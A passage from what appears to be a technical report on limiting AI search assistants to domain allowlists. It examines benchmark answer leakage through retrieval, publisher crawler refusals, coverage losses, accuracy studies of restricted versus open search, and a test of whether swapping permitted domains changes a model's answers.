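| Direct | The question was in the training data | Keeping the question private | – |
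| Derivative | The question's source document was in the training data | Controlling which sources the questions draw on | Keeping the question private |
| Temporal | The outcome was known by the time of training | Asking about matters still unresolved at that time | Controlling the sources |
| Distributional | The model has seen many questions of the same pattern | Varying the questions or generating new ones | Writing questions after training |
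| Acquired | The model finds the answer during the test | Isolation from the network, removal of stray answers, review of the log | Every measure that concerns training |

A domain list has no effect on the first four types, which all come from training. Angulo and colleagues divide the fifth, acquired leaks, into answers left in the test environment's own files, answers on the web, and answers the model gets by breaking out of its isolation. A list can reduce only the leaks from the web. They name network isolation as the main control for these leaks. It is far stricter than a list because it blocks unknown copies of the answers as well as known ones.

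Retrieval leaks also differ from the others because a single check cannot rule them out. A benchmark's publisher can check once whether its questions were private at release. But whether an agent found an answer depends on the agent, the search tool and the state of the web that day, so the paper argues that evaluators must certify each run. The same reasoning applies to an operator's list, because even if an audit in March finds no excluded publisher's articles on the permitted sites, one of those sites may reprint an article in April.

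Reports rarely contain enough information for this. Angulo's team had two outside coders read system cards, benchmark papers and third-party evaluations. In 21 of the 38 documents, the system had some way to obtain answers during the test, and only one of the 21 fully described its controls. The coders also found this category hard to apply. They agreed on 55% of the 29 documents in the main comparison, and more than half of their remaining disagreements were about whether the category applied at all. So the paper makes a fairly strong case that controls are underreported, but its count of adequate reports is not very reliable.

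### Sites with editors

An operator could reply that most of these leaks come from sites where anyone can post. Editors decide what appears on the sites of health agencies, journals and established reference works, so a list limited to those sites would exclude the flashcards, forums and anonymous datasets.

Valyu Deep Research, another commercial agent in the medical study, provides some evidence for this. It appears to draw on curated sources such as PubMed, and it retrieved no leaked answers to the 100 MedQA questions on which Gemini found 60. Zero in 100 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. The two agents differ in many other ways, but the obvious explanation is that the curated collection does not include exam sites.

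The researchers then gave Valyu 100 questions from PubMedQA, a benchmark whose questions come from PubMed abstracts. This time it retrieved leaked answers to 65 of them according to the paper's appendix, or 78% according to the main text. PubMed was as reputable as before, but the agent was searching the same collection the benchmark was built from, so the permitted source also contained the answers.

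The two results suggest that editorial control solves some operators' problems but not others'. A hospital that wants accurate answers would be pleased with an assistant that finds the right abstract on PubMed. The hospital relies on the editors' decision to publish, and who first said something is secondary, so the reply seems largely right for this purpose. An evaluator would be unhappy with the same retrieval, because the test was supposed to measure reasoning.

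Limiting an allowlist to sites with editors doesn't avoid licensing problems either, because newspaper editors choose to print agency stories. An operator without a licence from the agency would need a list of sites that publish only their own work, which excludes most newspapers.

Some respectable sites also exercise less control than their reputation suggests. The medical researchers had to include an arXiv paper in their list of suspicious addresses because it reproduced questions from MedXpertQA. ArXiv screens submissions but doesn't edit them. Many newspapers and journals also host reader comments on the same domain as their articles, so the filter can't separate the two. None of these studies measured how often false claims, as opposed to test answers, reach models through well-edited sites. The leakage rates can't be used to estimate this, because editors who try to keep out false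 claims have no reason to keep out correct exam answers.

### Matching the content itself

If the address doesn't identify the content, software can examine the content. Han and colleagues recommend searching retrieved text for exact benchmark questions, in addition to filtering sites. The medical study used a more flexible score for question wording:

overlap = length of the longest run of text shared by page and question ÷ length of the question

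A perfect copy scores 1 on any website. If a copy of a 600-character question changes the patient's age from 45 to 46 in the middle of the text, the longest shared run is about 300 characters and the score falls to 0.5. A paraphrase may score close to 0. The study's second step, in which a model reads and judges the page, costs more and accounted for $221 of the $858 that the researchers spent.

Matching requires a copy of the text that the operator wants to exclude. It suits evaluators because they have the test questions. An operator who blocks a publisher for lack of a licence may not have the publisher's articles to compare, and an operator who wants only material from five health agencies would need a copy of all other text. A record of where each passage came from would be more useful to that second operator.

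Copies of scientific papers are easier to block because papers have permanent identifiers, such as DOIs. *BioStudyBench* blocks each source study by its DOI and PubMed numbers as well as by the publisher's addresses. This catches even an unknown aggregator if it lists the paper under its DOI. It would miss a blog post that describes the findings without the identifier, and the benchmark avoids that risk by switching off general web search.

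*PACE* (2026), a system for proving mathematical conjectures, keeps fuller records. For each paper, its literature search returns the title and abstract of the latest version released before a cutoff date, but no other text from the paper. Each result includes that version's verified release date, a link to the exact version, and a content hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. If the search finds nothing or the service fails, the software does not search the live web instead. Anyone can look up what the agent received and confirm that it hasn't changed since.

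Few ordinary web pages have verified dates or numbered versions, so an operator can't simply add such records to a general search tool. A complete record can prove which version of a newspaper's page the model read, but a hash of that page doesn't show whether the newspaper's own reporter or a blocked news agency wrote the story. To find out who wrote it, the operator needs the byline and has to trust that the newspaper printed it correctly.

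## What restriction does to coverage and answer quality

An allowlist permits a site to appear in the results but doesn't guarantee that it will. Coverage, meaning the permitted material that the model can get, depends on four further conditions. The search engine must have indexed the page, the publisher must allow the provider's crawler (the program that downloads pages), the software must be able to read the page, and the ranking must place it among the few results that the model receives.

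Suppose an operator builds an assistant for health policy questions and lets it search only ten sites: five government agencies, a drug regulator, two newspapers, a medical journal and a patients' charity.

| Condition | Sites that fail it | Sites left |
|---|---|---|
| The index contains the site | One agency, whose site is new | 9 |
| The publisher admits the crawler | Both newspapers | 7 |
| The software can read the pages | The journal (paywall) and the regulator (scanned documents) | 5 |
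| The ranking returns the pages | The charity, which always ranks below the agencies | 4 |

The settings still show ten sites, and no error message has appeared, but the four that still return results are all government agencies. If the operator included the newspapers and the charity so that the assistant could report criticism of those agencies, it no longer can. The operator can find such losses by allowing one site at a time and searching for the title of a page on it.

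### Publishers that refuse AI crawlers

Publishers use `robots.txt`, a file at the root of a site, to ask specific crawlers not to visit certain paths. Compliance is voluntary. AI companies each run several crawlers, so a publisher can refuse the one that collects training data and still allow those that serve search. IPTC, a news industry standards body, tracks the choices of about 500 publishers in *AI preferences and opt-out signals*. The table shows the share that refuse each crawler.

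| Company | Training | Search index | Opening pages for a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 38.1% (GPTBot) | 20.0% (OAI-SearchBot) | 24.8% (ChatGPT-User) |
| Anthropic | 37.5% (ClaudeBot) | 19.3% (Claude-SearchBot) | 18.3% (Claude-User) |
| Perplexity | – | 29.7% (PerplexityBot) | 18.7% (Perplexity-User) |

At a refusal rate of 20%, an operator who lists ten of these publishers should expect two of them to be missing from the index. If refusals were independent, the chance of keeping all ten would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. But only 1.2% of the publishers refuse bingbot, which collects pages for Microsoft's Bing. A provider that gets its results from an ordinary search engine could therefore return extracts from publishers that refuse its own crawlers, and then fail to open the full pages.

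Refusal is much rarer on the web as a whole than among large news sites. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 6.5% of the top million sites refused ChatGPT-User in August and September 2025. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that 71% of almost 100 top British and American news sites refused crawlers used for live search. That figure comes from *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?*, a study by the marketing software company BuzzStream. It counts any site that refuses at least one of four crawlers, so it overstates the loss for a single provider. Search Engine Journal gives a figure of 66% for Claude-Web, but a rule against that crawler name doesn't cover Claude-User or Claude-SearchBot.

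Publishers have a commercial reason to block AI crawlers, which send them few visitors for the number of pages they download. According to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), Google's search crawler downloaded about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent back in mid-2025, compared with 1,700 for OpenAI's crawler and 73,000 for Anthropic's. The figures come from Cloudflare, which carries over 16% of internet traffic and began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025. Some news outlets block every popular AI crawler except the one whose owner pays them for a licence. An operator who allowlists the same newspaper with two providers may therefore get its articles from only one of them.

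Reputable news sites are also more likely than misinformation sites to refuse AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent organisation. Among sites with a `robots.txt` file, 60.0% of the reputable ones refused at least one AI crawler, against 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The reputable share had been 23% in September 2023. These figures cover 63 crawlers, many of which collect training data, but between 40% and 50% of the reputable sites refused ChatGPT-User itself.

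If this pattern carries through to search results, open search leans towards misinformation, which strengthens the case for an allowlist. But an allowlist can only exclude the misinformation sites. It can't restore newspapers that refuse AI crawlers, so a list of reputable newspapers is likely to lose an unusually large share of its entries. Checking each site's `robots.txt` won't reveal all of these losses. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also requested pages under the names of AI crawlers, including two of Anthropic's, and 16.9% of the reputable sites refused both. More than half of those sites had no matching rule in `robots.txt`.

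### Provider blocklists and search indexes

Providers can also block sites. In Code sessions, Anthropic's fetch tool checks with the company's servers whether a domain is on Anthropic's blocklist before opening a page. If the servers don't respond, the tool doesn't open the page. Administrators can turn this check off. The documentation doesn't include the blocklist, so operators can't compare it with an allowlist in advance. Cowork sessions in the same app don't have this check, so a site might open there but not in a Code session.

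The providers' search engines differ even more. Amani and colleagues found that Reddit and YouTube were missing from Claude's results in the donated conversations, while DeepSeek's engine often returned Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media and shopping site, which no other provider's engine returned. The study doesn't establish why. A site could be missing because the provider blocked it, the publisher refused access or the index never included it, and an outside observer couldn't tell which. An operator who allows Reddit to collect patients' experiences might get plenty of material with ChatGPT and none with Claude.

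A few sites also supply much of what the engines return. In the conversations, the top ten domains accounted for 21.3% of ChatGPT's results and 32.3% of Grok's. In the researchers' API tests, the shares were 47.8% and 29%. Traditional search is concentrated too. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that AI search engines spread their results more evenly across domains than Google and Bing do, and shared only 38% of domains with them. An operator who tests a list's coverage with Google searches is therefore testing a rather different set of sites from those an AI search engine would return.

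The number of results also matters, especially if a tool ranks pages first and applies the allowlist afterwards. ChatGPT's engine returned an average of 14 results per query, Claude's and Grok's about nine, and DeepSeek's about five. If each unfiltered result independently had a one in ten chance of being on an operator's allowlist, the chance that filtering would remove all n results from a search would be 0.9ⁿ.

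| Results before filtering | Chance that none is on the list |
|---|---|
| 14 | 23% |
| 9 | 39% |
| 5 | 59% |

A tool that applies the list inside the index, as Amazon's AgentCore does, can replace excluded results with permitted pages from further down the ranking. Amani and colleagues' figures all come from searches without an operator's list, mostly in English, so they don't measure how well each provider searches within a list. Operators therefore need to test the same list's coverage separately with each provider.

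### When nothing matches

When a search finds no permitted page, Anthropic's API returns an empty list, not an error. The application therefore has to distinguish between Claude not searching, a search failing, and a search working but finding nothing. The API returns a success status code in all three cases and puts any search error inside the response. Each search also counts as one use however many results it returns, so Claude can use up its search allowance on an allowlist that doesn't cover the question.

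When Claude filters search results with code, a developer using the newest version of the web search tool can leave the raw results out of the response. This shortens the response, but the application can no longer detect a search that returned nothing by checking for an empty list.

Once an application detects an empty search, it can abstain, widen the search or let the model answer unaided. If the operator has a licensing problem or private data to protect, the application can't widen the search to the open web, so it should usually abstain. If the operator uses a list for quality, the application can widen the search and warn the reader that the new sources are not the usual ones. Without a rule for empty searches, the model may sensibly try other search terms, or it may answer from its training memory in the same confident tone it uses when it has search results.

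Models often answer less accurately without search, though not always. Amani and colleagues reran the prompts on which each model had chosen to search, this time with search switched off, and had a judge model score factual accuracy from 1 to 5. GPT-5.3-chat fell from 3.50 to 2.81, Grok 4.3 from 3.81 to 3.30 and DeepSeek's model from 3.13 to 2.50, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose slightly, from 3.29 to 3.41. Claude had searched on far more of the prompts than GPT-5.3-chat, including many that GPT-5.3-chat answered without searching, so its answers may have depended less on search. The scores are rough, since the judge model's scores were within one point of the human raters' on only 67% of a small sample.

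The evidence is better that a model can abstain when its sources don't contain an answer. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) tested a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union, ahead of an August 2026 referendum on whether Iceland should resume membership talks. Google's Gemini answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 stored articles and once from the open web. Reviewers judged that it had answered the question in 48.5% of their evaluations when it used the stored articles, against 91.5% when it used web search. But 87% of the failed responses from the stored articles included a statement that the material was insufficient. An operator who counts only answered questions would score these honest refusals the same as evasions.

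### Tests of restricted and open search

*Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of an enforced allowlist. It used 130 existing questions based on American Academy of Neurology guidelines. Half asked for facts and half described a patient. Three Perplexity models answered every question four times with open search and four times with search limited to `aan.com`, the academy's site, and `neurology.org`, the site of its journals. Two neurologists rated the answers as correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which system had produced them, and a third settled disagreements.

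| Model | Correct, open search | Correct, two sites only | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% | 17.7 points |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% | 7.9 points |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% | 7.8 points |

The gains are statistically significant for all three models. The share of wrong answers fell by about a third in the weakest model but hardly changed in the stronger two, so in those two the list mainly turned inaccurate answers into correct ones. The paper also claims that the list halved the variation between repeated answers, but the example in its text compares unrestricted Sonar, whose ratings varied on 32.5% of questions, with restricted Sonar-Pro, whose ratings varied on 13.3%. Some of that difference may come from the better model rather than the list.

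Sources seemed to affect answer ratings less for better models. Sonar's answers had half the odds of a higher rating when they cited at least one nonprofessional source, such as a blog or a general health portal, and roughly double the odds when they cited the academy's material. Neither kind of source had a significant effect on Sonar-Reasoning-Pro's ratings. The models date from March 2025, and today's are much stronger, so the same list may now help less.

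A more serious problem is that the questions came from guidelines published on the two permitted sites, so the list directed the models to the documents containing the answers. Masanneck and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the gain probably came from using authoritative sources in general. They cite OpenEvidence, a medical search product limited to biomedical literature, as having done about as well as the restricted models. But its score of 82.5% was closer to the 81.2% that Sonar-Reasoning-Pro scored with open search than to the 89.0% that Sonar-Reasoning-Pro scored with the list. The systems differ in too many ways for this comparison to be conclusive, but it gives the argument little support. The researchers suggest a better test, which would keep the American questions but allow only European guidelines.

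*A head-to-head comparison of the accuracy of commercially available large language models* found no such gain in its infection control test, but GPT-4 had answered nearly every question correctly without the CDC restriction, so its score could hardly have risen.

The Icelandic study tested a stricter limit than a domain list, because it compared stored articles with open search. Among answers that addressed the question, accuracy was about the same, at 89% with the stored articles and 85% with the web, and the difference could be chance. The stored articles did better on relevant sources (78% against 65%) and on whether a reviewer would publish the answer with minor edits (87% against 72%). These comparisons somewhat favour the stored articles, because each method is judged only on the questions it answered, and those answered with the stored articles may have been easier.

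The same project tested a list of trusted domains, but only as an instruction in the prompt. With the list, 21% of Gemini's citations went to listed sites, compared with 12% without it. Enforcing the list in software would have removed the 79% of citations that went to unlisted sites, and the experiment didn't test whether the remaining sources would have been enough for good answers.

Coverage can change even when the list stays the same. The service's web search never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, in 287 answers. In the prompt experiment, the same model and search tool cited RÚV 50 times with the trusted list and 50 times without it. The two tests were a few days apart and otherwise differed mainly in the format in which the researchers collected citations. A coverage test therefore has to use the application's real settings, and a site's absence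 from one run doesn't prove that the index lacks it.

### Poor sources and lost sources

Open search does bring in bad pages. In *SAFESEARCH*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) classified 8,933 highly ranked results for ordinary queries and found that 380, or 4.3%, came from content farms and similar sites. If such pages occurred at random, a model that received ten results would get at least one of them 36% of the time. The researchers also put 1,000 health questions to a small open model, Qwen3-8B, with and without search. Search changed its yes-or-no answer to 46 of them, often in favour of a risky or unproven treatment. The researchers chose obscure and unsettled questions, and a stronger model might have been misled less often, but a wrong answer to any of them could hurt somebody.

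Checking only the finished answers wouldn't catch every bad source. In the Icelandic study, reviewers flagged at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 35% of the web answers they examined. Those answers read about as well as the others and addressed the question about as often, but reviewers were less willing to publish them, so a careful editor would notice some of the bad sources.

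A fixed allowlist can also make annotators' decisions more consistent. If each annotator chose which sites to trust, two of them could label the same claim differently. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), a benchmark built on Japanese web searches, allows only domains that an outside institution has vetted, and fixes the list before any search. The list includes sites that Wikipedia's editors have repeatedly accepted as references, because the other groups on it miss useful sources.

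The cost is that a list removes good pages along with bad ones. Icelandic reviewers flagged about 10% of the sources cited in web answers, while 79% of the citations in the prompt experiment were outside the trusted list. If both rates applied to the same 100 citations, enforcing the list would remove 79 of them, and at most ten would be ones that a reviewer had flagged. That is about seven unflagged citations lost for each flagged one, at best. (Reviewers hadn't necessarily approved of the unflagged sources, and the two rates come from different runs.)

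Restricting sources removes some pages that would have corroborated an answer. The two permitted sites in the neurology test belong to the same academy and its journals, so their agreement adds little to what a reader learns from either one. A model limited to those sites can't discover that European neurologists recommend something else. A restriction can also exclude recent information. The Icelandic archive dates from 2011 to 2013. The only fault reviewers could record for its articles was being out of date, and they made that complaint 18 times. Live sites on an allowlist can be more current, but only if their owners update them.

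The effect on dissenting views is harder to judge. Only two of the news outlets that the Icelandic service cited had readers who leaned nationalist, and both were among the alternative outlets that reviewers flagged. The reviewers objected mainly to opinion pieces and partisan reporting, which are reasonable grounds for rejecting a source of facts. But a list based on their flags would remove mostly one side of a referendum debate, and Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that readers could see the reviewers as pro-EU. They also warn that an approved list gives editorial power to whoever maintains it, which is awkward for a public body. An operator could exclude such outlets for questions of fact but keep them for questions about what people believe.

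Whether restriction improves answers overall depends heavily on how many questions the list covers. Let q be the share of questions that the permitted sites can answer, and suppose that the model abstains on the rest. If open search would do equally well on both kinds of question, the list gives more correct answers only when

q > accuracy with open search ÷ accuracy with the list on covered questions

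Given the neurology results, q must exceed 77% (60.4 ÷ 78.1) for Sonar and 91% for the two stronger models. The Icelandic archive, which answered about half the questions, would be far below both thresholds. An operator who considers a wrong answer much worse than no answer could accept a lower q.

Neither study tests an enforced list when the permitted sites answer only some of the questions, which is the comparison operators most need. Such a test would run a current model with the list on and off, using one set of questions with answers on the permitted sites and another with answers elsewhere. It would count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, and check whether the cited pages support the claims. To detect a rise in accuracy from 80% to 88% with 80% power, each set would need about 325 questions in each condition, or fewer if both conditions used the same questions.

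## Whether a domain list gives a knowledge boundary that can be swapped

An allowlist can raise accuracy even though some of the correct answers owe nothing to the permitted sites, because the model already knew them. Many operators wouldn't mind. But suppose a company sells one medical assistant to hospitals in two countries and wants each version to follow that country's health agency. It would like to change one domain in the list and have the answers change to match, as they might if it exchanged one fixed corpus for another. A knowledge boundary that works like this has to meet four conditions:

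- Closure: no factual claim in an answer comes from outside the chosen sources.
- Inspectability: somebody can list the contents and read them.
- Stability: the contents stay the same until the operator changes them.
- Swappability: when the operator replaces the sources, the answers change to match the new ones.

Closure can apply only to factual claims, because a model needs the language and general knowledge it learned in training to read a page at all. It is hard to observe, because the model may answer from training memory (what it can state without retrieving anything). Swappability is easier to test and gives indirect evidence about closure. If the model can get a claim only from its sources, it can't keep making that claim once they are replaced by sources that contradict it. A successful swap doesn't prove closure, though, because a model might adopt the new agency's advice and still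 add a detail from memory.

### Exchanging one Wikipedia for another

The original demonstration is in Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system connected BART, a small language model by today's standards, to a searchable index of Wikipedia. They built one index from the December 2016 edition and another from December 2018, and listed 82 world leaders who had changed between the two dates. They asked the system the same questions with each index, in the form "Who is the President of Peru?", and compared the answers with the leaders of both years.

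| Index | Named the 2016 leader | Named the 2018 leader | Named neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% | 26% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% | 20% |

The last column follows from the other two. Nobody retrained the model between the two runs, whereas a model without an index would have needed further training to learn the new names. The index was also ordinary text, so people could read and edit it.

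The swap mostly worked. Among answers that named either leader, 95% matched the 2016 index when the system used it, and 85% matched the 2018 index when the system used that one. Articles from 2018 also mention former leaders, so the system may sometimes have found the right article but taken a former leader's name from it. Some names may also have come from BART's training. The test had no run without an index, so it can't separate these explanations.

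Another result in the paper suggests that the model's memory did contribute to answers. On Natural Questions, a standard set of questions people had typed into a search engine, the system was right 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved documents contained the answer. Lewis and colleagues also gave BART the opening words of a Hemingway title without any documents, and it completed the title and described the book.

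The test has other limits as evidence about domain lists. With 82 questions, the 70% and 68% are each uncertain by about ten percentage points. Both indexes were editions of one encyclopedia, so swapping them changed the date of the sources but not the publisher. The researchers had also trained the search component and the model together to answer questions from Wikipedia. An operator with a domain list uses a general-purpose model, which stores far more knowledge than BART did, and a search engine that someone else runs.

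### The argument for a domain list

Someone who thinks that a domain list can do the same job with live websites could argue as follows:

1. The software checks every channel through which outside text can reach the model.
2. A page's address identifies the source of its content.
3. The operator knows which pages the list permits, and those pages are stable.
4. The model's answer depends on what it retrieved.

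So the permitted sites form a knowledge boundary, and an operator who exchanges the list exchanges the knowledge behind the answers.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Many lists leave some channels unchecked, such as provider-run search or connected tools, and permitted sites often carry material that first appeared elsewhere. An operator can fix much of this by switching off tools and choosing sites that publish mainly their own work. It is harder to ensure that pages stay stable and that the answer depends on them, because the operator controls neither the websites nor the model's training.

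### Whether the permitted pages are known and stable

An entry such as `who.int` permits whatever its owner publishes there, including pages that don't exist yet. None of the vendors discussed here gives operators a list of the pages in its search index. An operator can use OpenAI's `sources` field to record which pages the model has consulted, but this record doesn't show what the model might find later.

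The same question can also bring up different pages on different days, even if the list stays the same. The site may have edited a page, or the search engine may have indexed new ones or changed its ranking. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to stop testing research agents on live search. When the search engine can't be inspected and its contents keep changing, other researchers can't reproduce a score or tell how much of it is due to the model.

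Knowing a page's address doesn't guarantee access to its text either. Chen and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to find supporting web pages for a set of difficult questions, and it returned addresses for 1,142 of the questions. They dropped 137 of these questions (12%) because at least one page failed to download. o3 had made up some of the addresses, so the share of real pages that had become unavailable was probably smaller.

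Small changes add up when an answer needs several pages. The questions in BrowseComp-Plus have an average of about six supporting documents each. If every page had a 2% chance per month of changing in a way that mattered, the chance that all six would still support the answer a year later would be 0.98⁷², or about 23%. (The 2% is only an illustration, and a real rate would vary greatly between sites.)

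A hospital may welcome much of this change. It trusts the health agency to decide what the agency's pages should contain, and it wants new guidance to reach patients without waiting for the assistant's operator to approve it. The operator then needs the agency to remain stable more than it needs the text to stay the same. But changing pages also make it harder for the operator to explain why an answer changed. The cause could be a revised page, a new search ranking or a new version of the model, and it may be impossible to tell which unless the operator saved the retrieved text.

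### How much a model can answer without search

Switching search off is one way to find out whether answers depend on retrieval. Wang and colleagues did this with Tongyi Deep Research, the open agent in their study of leaked medical exam answers.

| Benchmark | Questions | Correct without search | Correct with search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 89.00% | 91.28% | 2.3 points |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 91.96% | 94.86% | 2.9 points |
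| Medbullets | 298 | 73.15% | 76.17% | 3.0 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam, checked biology and chemistry questions | 149 | 15.44% | 24.83% | 9.4 points |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 28.45% | 40.61% | 12.2 points |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 72.47% | 87.34% | 14.9 points |

The agent hardly needed the web on MedQA, where it scored 89.00% without search and 91.28% with it. It must have answered at least 80% of the questions correctly both times, since 89.00 + 91.28 − 100 = 80.28. MedQA questions have four options, so some of the correct answers without search were lucky guesses. If the agent guessed at random on every question it couldn't otherwise answer, it could answer about 85% without guessing. The same correction gives about 20% for MedXpertQA, which has ten options per question.

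The agent's base model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, already had most of the MedQA knowledge before the developers trained it to do research, answering 83.58% of the questions correctly. Step Deep Research, a commercial system, also answered most MedQA questions without search. On the first 100, it scored 92% without search and 93% with it.

Search contributed proportionally much more on the Humanity's Last Exam questions, raising the number of correct answers from 23 to 37 out of 149. Some of the gains in the table, especially on MedMCQA, came from leaked exam answers. Using a leaked answer still counts as relying on retrieval, but the web has fewer copied answers to ordinary questions from patients, so the gains may overstate how much search would contribute to a hospital's assistant.

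These scores show that the agent could have answered most MedQA questions from memory, but it may still have taken the answers from web pages when search was on. An operator would learn more by swapping the sources behind these questions, because the answers on the pages could then differ from those in the model's memory.

### Old questions and new facts

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tries to separate memory from search more directly. It starts with BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions about obscure facts that people find very hard to locate on the web. Each model got four attempts without tools and was told to make its best guess when uncertain. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one attempt, which is a large share for a benchmark meant to require searching.

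Next, the researchers had the models search the fixed document collection from BrowseComp-Plus, with every document that supported the correct answer to a question removed. This left irrelevant documents and misleading ones on similar subjects. They also wrote LiveBrowseComp, a set of 335 questions that depend on facts published in the previous 90 days. They took the facts from continuously updated databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes, and filtered out well-known events. Separate verifiers checked that each question had a single answer and that no older page would supply the recent fact.

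The table shows the six models with results in all four conditions. In the "No tools" and "Evidence removed" columns, a question counts as correct if any of four attempts was right. The other two columns give the average score across four attempts with live search.

| Model | No tools | Evidence removed | BrowseComp, live search | LiveBrowseComp, live search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% | 59.0% | 28.5% |
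| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% | 68.0% | 33.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% | 60.4% | 28.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% | 60.6% | 30.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% | 62.4% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% | 61.4% | 38.3% |

When the supporting documents were missing, average accuracy fell to 6.2%, from 26.1% with no tools. The researchers treat this as a failure, because a good agent should keep a plausible answer when a search finds nothing useful. The drop is partly good news for an operator who wants answers to come only from permitted sources. The models gave far fewer correct answers that the documents didn't support, so retrieval strongly affected their answers. But they still gave some, and the scores don't show how many of the other answers were refusals, the only ones a hospital would be happy with, and how many were errors taken from misleading documents.

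The instructions may explain part of the fall. The researchers told models without tools to commit to a best guess, but in their usual search prompt they told models to avoid unsupported speculation. A model that followed both instructions would give fewer remembered answers when searching, even if the documents did not influence it.

There is also evidence that models often ignore useful documents. The researchers checked whether a model used supporting evidence in its reasoning or answer within three rounds of retrieving it. The four models they report did so 24.7% to 32.2% of the time. These rates probably understate how often the models used the evidence, because they may have used some of it later or already had the same fact from another page.

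Without tools, every model tested scored below 2% on the LiveBrowseComp questions. With live search, the 11 models in the main comparison scored between 28.0% and 43.2%. Memory can account for at most a small part of those scores, so nearly every correct answer must have depended on something the model retrieved. The claim that answers depend on retrieval is therefore close to true for recent and obscure facts.

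It is less clear how much memory explains the lower scores on the new questions. All 11 models scored lower on LiveBrowseComp than on BrowseComp, by 14 to 36 points. (The paper's summary gives a range of 25 to 40, which doesn't match its own results.) If memory were the whole explanation, MiniMax M2.5 should have fallen much further than GLM 5.1, since it had answered almost twice as many of the old questions without tools. But it fell by 32 points and GLM 5.1 by 34. People solved 31% of the new questions they tried and 30% of the old ones, which suggests the new ones weren't harder to research. However, all the agents used the same search service, and the researchers acknowledge that its coverage may have affected the scores.

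For the company with hospitals in two countries, these results suggest that the list will have the most control over answers about this month's safety notice and the least over answers to standard textbook questions. This is a problem because two national agencies may well disagree about a long-established treatment, and the model's training data includes thousands of pages about it.

### A swap test

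An operator can test whether the knowledge boundary can be swapped by replacing one agency's domain with another's and asking a question on which their guidance differs. OpenAI's sample allowlist contains both `www.who.int` and `www.cdc.gov`, which could easily be put in separate lists. In an invented example, Agency A tells patients to stay at home for five days after a certain infection, and Agency B tells them ten.

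The operator asks the model how long a patient should stay at home, without naming an agency or a country, under three conditions: search off, only A's domain allowed, and only B's domain allowed. Each run needs a new conversation so that text from an earlier search isn't in the model's context. The operator should also require a search when an allowlist is active, because OpenAI's default setting lets the model decide whether to search.

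Suppose that the model answers "five days" with search off. The results with the two lists could then look like this:

| With A's domain | With B's domain | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five days | Ten days | The answer followed the sources on this point | Whether other questions give the same result |
| Five days | Five days | The model preferred its memory, never received B's advice, or found A's advice on B's site | The text retrieved from B's site |
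| Ten days | Ten days | B's advice reached the model through A's site or an unchecked channel | The source log for the run with A's domain |
| Five days | No answer | The search didn't find B's advice, and the model didn't fall back on memory | Whether the tool can open B's page directly |
| Both figures | Both figures | Each site mentions the other's advice, or the model added a figure from memory | Whether each retrieved page contains both figures |
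| Ten days | Five days | The operator mixed up the lists, or each page quotes the other agency | The list sent with each request |
| Seven days | Seven days | The model remembered older advice, or both sites still display it | The dates on the retrieved pages |

An answer of "five days" with A's domain is weak evidence that the list works, because the model gives the same answer without any sources. Only the run with B's domain uses a source that contradicts the model's memory. An operator who tested only the agency it planned to use might conclude that the assistant was following the agency, when the agency's answer just matched the model's memory.

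Suppose the model follows the retrieved page with probability d and otherwise gives its remembered answer. With A's domain on the list, it will answer "five days" every time, whatever d is. With B's domain, it will answer "ten days" with probability d. If it gives that answer in 16 of 20 runs, the estimate of d is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 92%. This estimate applies only to that question. To estimate d for the whole application, the operator needs many questions, including some on which the model's remembered answer matches B's.

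Real agencies agree on most subjects, so suitable questions may be hard to find. The two agencies' pages also differ in length, clarity and search ranking. If B's figure is in the middle of a long document and A's is in a headline, the model may miss B's for reasons unrelated to memory. *MemoReason* (2026), a study of how memory affects a model's use of documents, identifies the same weakness in earlier experiments that compared real documents with fictitious ones. When the two sets contained different questions and evidence, researchers couldn't separate the effect of memory from a difference in difficulty.

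An operator could solve this by putting the same page on two test sites it controls and changing only the number of days. Any difference between the answers then comes from the number, apart from random variation between runs. Pairing the pages also helps the operator interpret mistakes. If the page lists ten days and the model answers five, the wrong answer matches the original fact, which points to memory more than to careless reading. Search engines may take a while to index new test pages, but the operator can give the model their addresses and test the fetch step right away.

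A model can pass this test and still draw on knowledge from outside the listed domains. It might correctly switch from five days to ten but also include a warning about fever that it remembers from training and that neither agency's page contains. Comparing the two answers wouldn't expose the warning, because it appears in both.

### Designs that meet more of the conditions

An operator who needs a firmer boundary can replace live search with sources that change less often or that it controls.

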